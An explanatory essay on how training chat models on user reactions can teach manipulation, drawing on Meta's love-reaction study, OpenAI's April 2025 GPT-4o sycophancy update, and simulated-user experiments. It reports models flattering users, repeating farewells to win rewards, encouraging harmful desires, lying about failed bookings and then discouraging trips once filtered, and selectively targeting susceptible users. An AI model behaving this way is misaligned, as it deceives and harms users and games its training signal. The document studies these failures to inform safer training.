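If training scores whole conversations, a model playing a character named Maren could earn more reward by hinting at a secret in her third message and withholding it until her fortieth, even if users found the hint a little dull. Scoring one reply at a time gives the model less direct incentive to give up immediate reward for the sake of later turns.

Guilt and flattery can earn a high score immediately, so they don't require planning. The score for a single reply may also include a prediction about what the user will do next. Chai's continuation labels marked the last replies before a user left as bad. If users usually stayed after a cliffhanger, such as a character hearing footsteps in an empty room, a reward model trained on these labels would score cliffhangers highly. The chat model could then learn to end replies on cliffhangers without planning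 what happens next in the story.

### Meta's love-reaction study

The most detailed public results from real users come from Meta AI, Meta's general assistant. Han and colleagues chose the "love" reaction as their signal partly because it was associated with retention. Users whose share of loved replies was ten percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. For thumbs up, the odds were 5% higher.

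Their reward model was trained on a million conversations, 10% of which had a love reaction. It often gave high scores to emotional farewells, such as one that urged the user to keep shining and reminded them they were loved. It was poor at telling true answers from false ones and sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals.

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three had the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, but the weight on predicted love reactions was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live A/B test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

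| Weight on love | Change in love reactions | Helpfulness score | Safety violations in offline tests | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Love reactions were so rare that a 28% increase meant only about 28 more per 100,000 replies. The largest increases were in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The replies became more cheerful but did not get longer.

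In the training data used by Han and colleagues, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a love reaction. Training with the highest weight on love reactions made such messages nearly four times as common. Han and colleagues identified reward hacking in this version of the model, which repeated its farewells to someone who was typing gibberish. In one sample, the version with the lower weight answered a greeting by telling the user it had been nice chatting. Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

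The reward model predicted love reactions well until the team trained on it. Across ten earlier models, its average scores correlated at 0.95 with changes in the live rate of these reactions.

Users tended to give hearts at the end of a chat, so the model learned to end chats. Its farewells were not an attempt to keep people talking, and they probably did little harm.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

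OpenAI had a more serious problem when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. The company believed that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thought that user feedback, which can favour agreeable replies, had probably amplified the shift.

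In small A/B tests, users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its launch checks and released the model because of the positive signals from users. It changed the model's instructions on the Sunday after the release and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight. It also promised to block future launches over behaviour problems, even when A/B tests looked good.

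A widely used OpenAI product became more manipulative after the company began training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. But OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used fresh data and its memory of users. It called its explanation an early assessment and published no test that isolated the effect of the ratings.

### Simulated users who reward harm

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied the effect of feedback alone, using language models in place of users. The team created 128,000 opening situations in four settings where a harmful reply could win approval.

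| Setting | What won approval | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful desire, such as taking drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking a trip | No mention that the booking had failed | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful | The user tried it and enjoyed it | Leave out the risks and nudge the user to try it |
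| Political questions | Agreement | Endorse even extreme views |

The team started with a small Llama 3 model that its developer had trained to be safe. After each batch of conversations, they updated the model with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), a relative of DPO that needs only single replies marked good or bad, and used the updated model to produce the next batch. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The team got similar results with Google's Gemma 2 models, which had up to 27 billion parameters.

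The therapy and political conversations were each a single exchange, so the model could learn to manipulate without planning ahead. Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten turns and found no significant increase in harm. Training was unstable at that length, though, so a better training method might produce an increase.

In a later experiment in the therapy setting, only some users were susceptible. Their backgrounds implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they gave approval when it supported their harmful desires. The others preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage those users' desires while treating the rest properly. It did so even without being told outright that a user was gullible.

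A minority this small is enough because a model's replies depend on the conversation. If the model can identify the 2%, it can encourage them without losing approval from the other 98%.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they mixed in examples of safe behaviour, which made up as much as 75% of the training data in some runs. This did little to reduce harmful replies but improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Second, they had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. They tested several versions of this filter, including one with a written set of principles and one with a five-point scale of harm. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model instead learned to make users doubt whether they wanted to travel.

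Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the problem. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original. In one set of tests, the researchers asked the model to write out its reasoning, which nearly always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good.

The researchers designed the simulated users to reward harm. The experiments are strong evidence of how training on such feedback affects a model, but they can't show how many real people would give that feedback.

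### When the model can't tell who wants what

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, found a different outcome when users kept their wishes private. They trained a model on the emotional reactions of simulated users, some of whom secretly wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They varied the share of these users from 0% to 50%. They tested the model on 1,000 real posts by people asking whether they were in the wrong. Reddit users had judged half of these people to be at fault.

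The original model absolved 34% of the people at fault. Training with no validation-seekers barely changed that figure, but each increase of ten percentage points in their share raised it by three to four points. The trained model was still about as good at distinguishing people at fault from people who weren't, but it absolved both groups more often.

Asking for honesty hardly helped. Across the models trained with about a quarter or half of users seeking validation, the share of at-fault people the models absolved rose by 11 percentage points when those people asked to be told if they were wrong, compared with 13 points when they didn't ask.

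When Zhang and colleagues told the model during training what each user wanted, it learned to target users who wanted validation. It told them they were not at fault at least 96% of the time, whether or not that was true, and became stricter with everyone else. This agrees with Williams and colleagues' result.

Both outcomes seem possible in a character chat app. A user who reveals little might get the same pleas as everyone else, because the model has little evidence of whether they welcome them. But in a chat that has lasted months, a user may have told Maren that they have nobody else to talk to. Models can respond to such details even without new training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a short profile of the user before a message, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models.

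Zhang and colleagues' controlled experiments also relied on simulated users, and mostly on one small model. They separately tested six publicly released models that other teams had trained for empathy. Five were more likely than their base models to absolve people who were at fault and had asked for honesty. Those five also differed from their base models in other ways, so the comparison is weaker evidence that empathy training caused the difference.

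### Would the usual safeguards prevent this?

Meta made paid annotators' preferences the main reward for its characters. This probably helps, because an annotator has less reason than a lonely user to become attached to Maren. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge it, so it can't exploit their weaknesses. But it can learn about annotators who chat with it themselves, as some of Meta's did. Meta also asked its annotators which reply was more engaging, and they too could choose a plea.

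Automated judges can have a similar bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained models with written scoring guides that promoted values such as supportiveness and social harmony, or their opposites. Models trained to promote the values agreed inappropriately more often than models trained on the opposites, by 0.3 percentage points after ten steps of training and 3 points after 1,000. The researchers had picked 20 values that seemed likely to cause this, but values they picked at random had mixed effects.

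Safety filters on prompts and replies are good at catching content that breaks a clear rule, but a character can pressure a user to keep chatting without breaking one, for example by saying "Ten more minutes?" at midnight. A stricter filter might catch obvious guilt-tripping but miss subtler pressure, much as the booking model moved from lying to discouragement.

Limiting the optimisation reduces the damage, but the model still shifts in the same direction. Han and colleagues saw no repetitive farewells at the lower weight on love reactions, but the share of replies containing "bye" still nearly tripled. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, users' preferences mattered more than how far a model drifted from the original. Models trained without validation-seekers hardly changed how often they absolved people, however far they drifted.

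Shapira and colleagues propose reducing the reward for responses that show an unwanted trait by just enough that training leaves the trait no more common than before. In the Maren example, the penalty would be 0.4 points for each plea. They prove that this penalty changes the trained model less than any other way of meeting the same limit, but they have not trained a model with it. A developer would also need a reliable way to detect the trait, which for Maren would mean distinguishing pleas that pressure the user from pleas that the story needs. Zhang and colleagues tried their own penalties for endorsing users, and the effects varied between training runs.

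Even if all of this is true, swipes may not have made any particular app manipulative. Characters may be clingy because their creators asked for that or because the pre-training data included love stories. Yang and colleagues found that preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. However, their models were trained using published recipes, not on swipes from people attached to a character.

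The lack of a public case of a model learning manipulation from swipes is only weak evidence that apps are safe. To find one, outsiders would need to compare a model's replies before and after training on swipes, with everything else unchanged. Neither Character.AI nor Chai is known to have published such a comparison.
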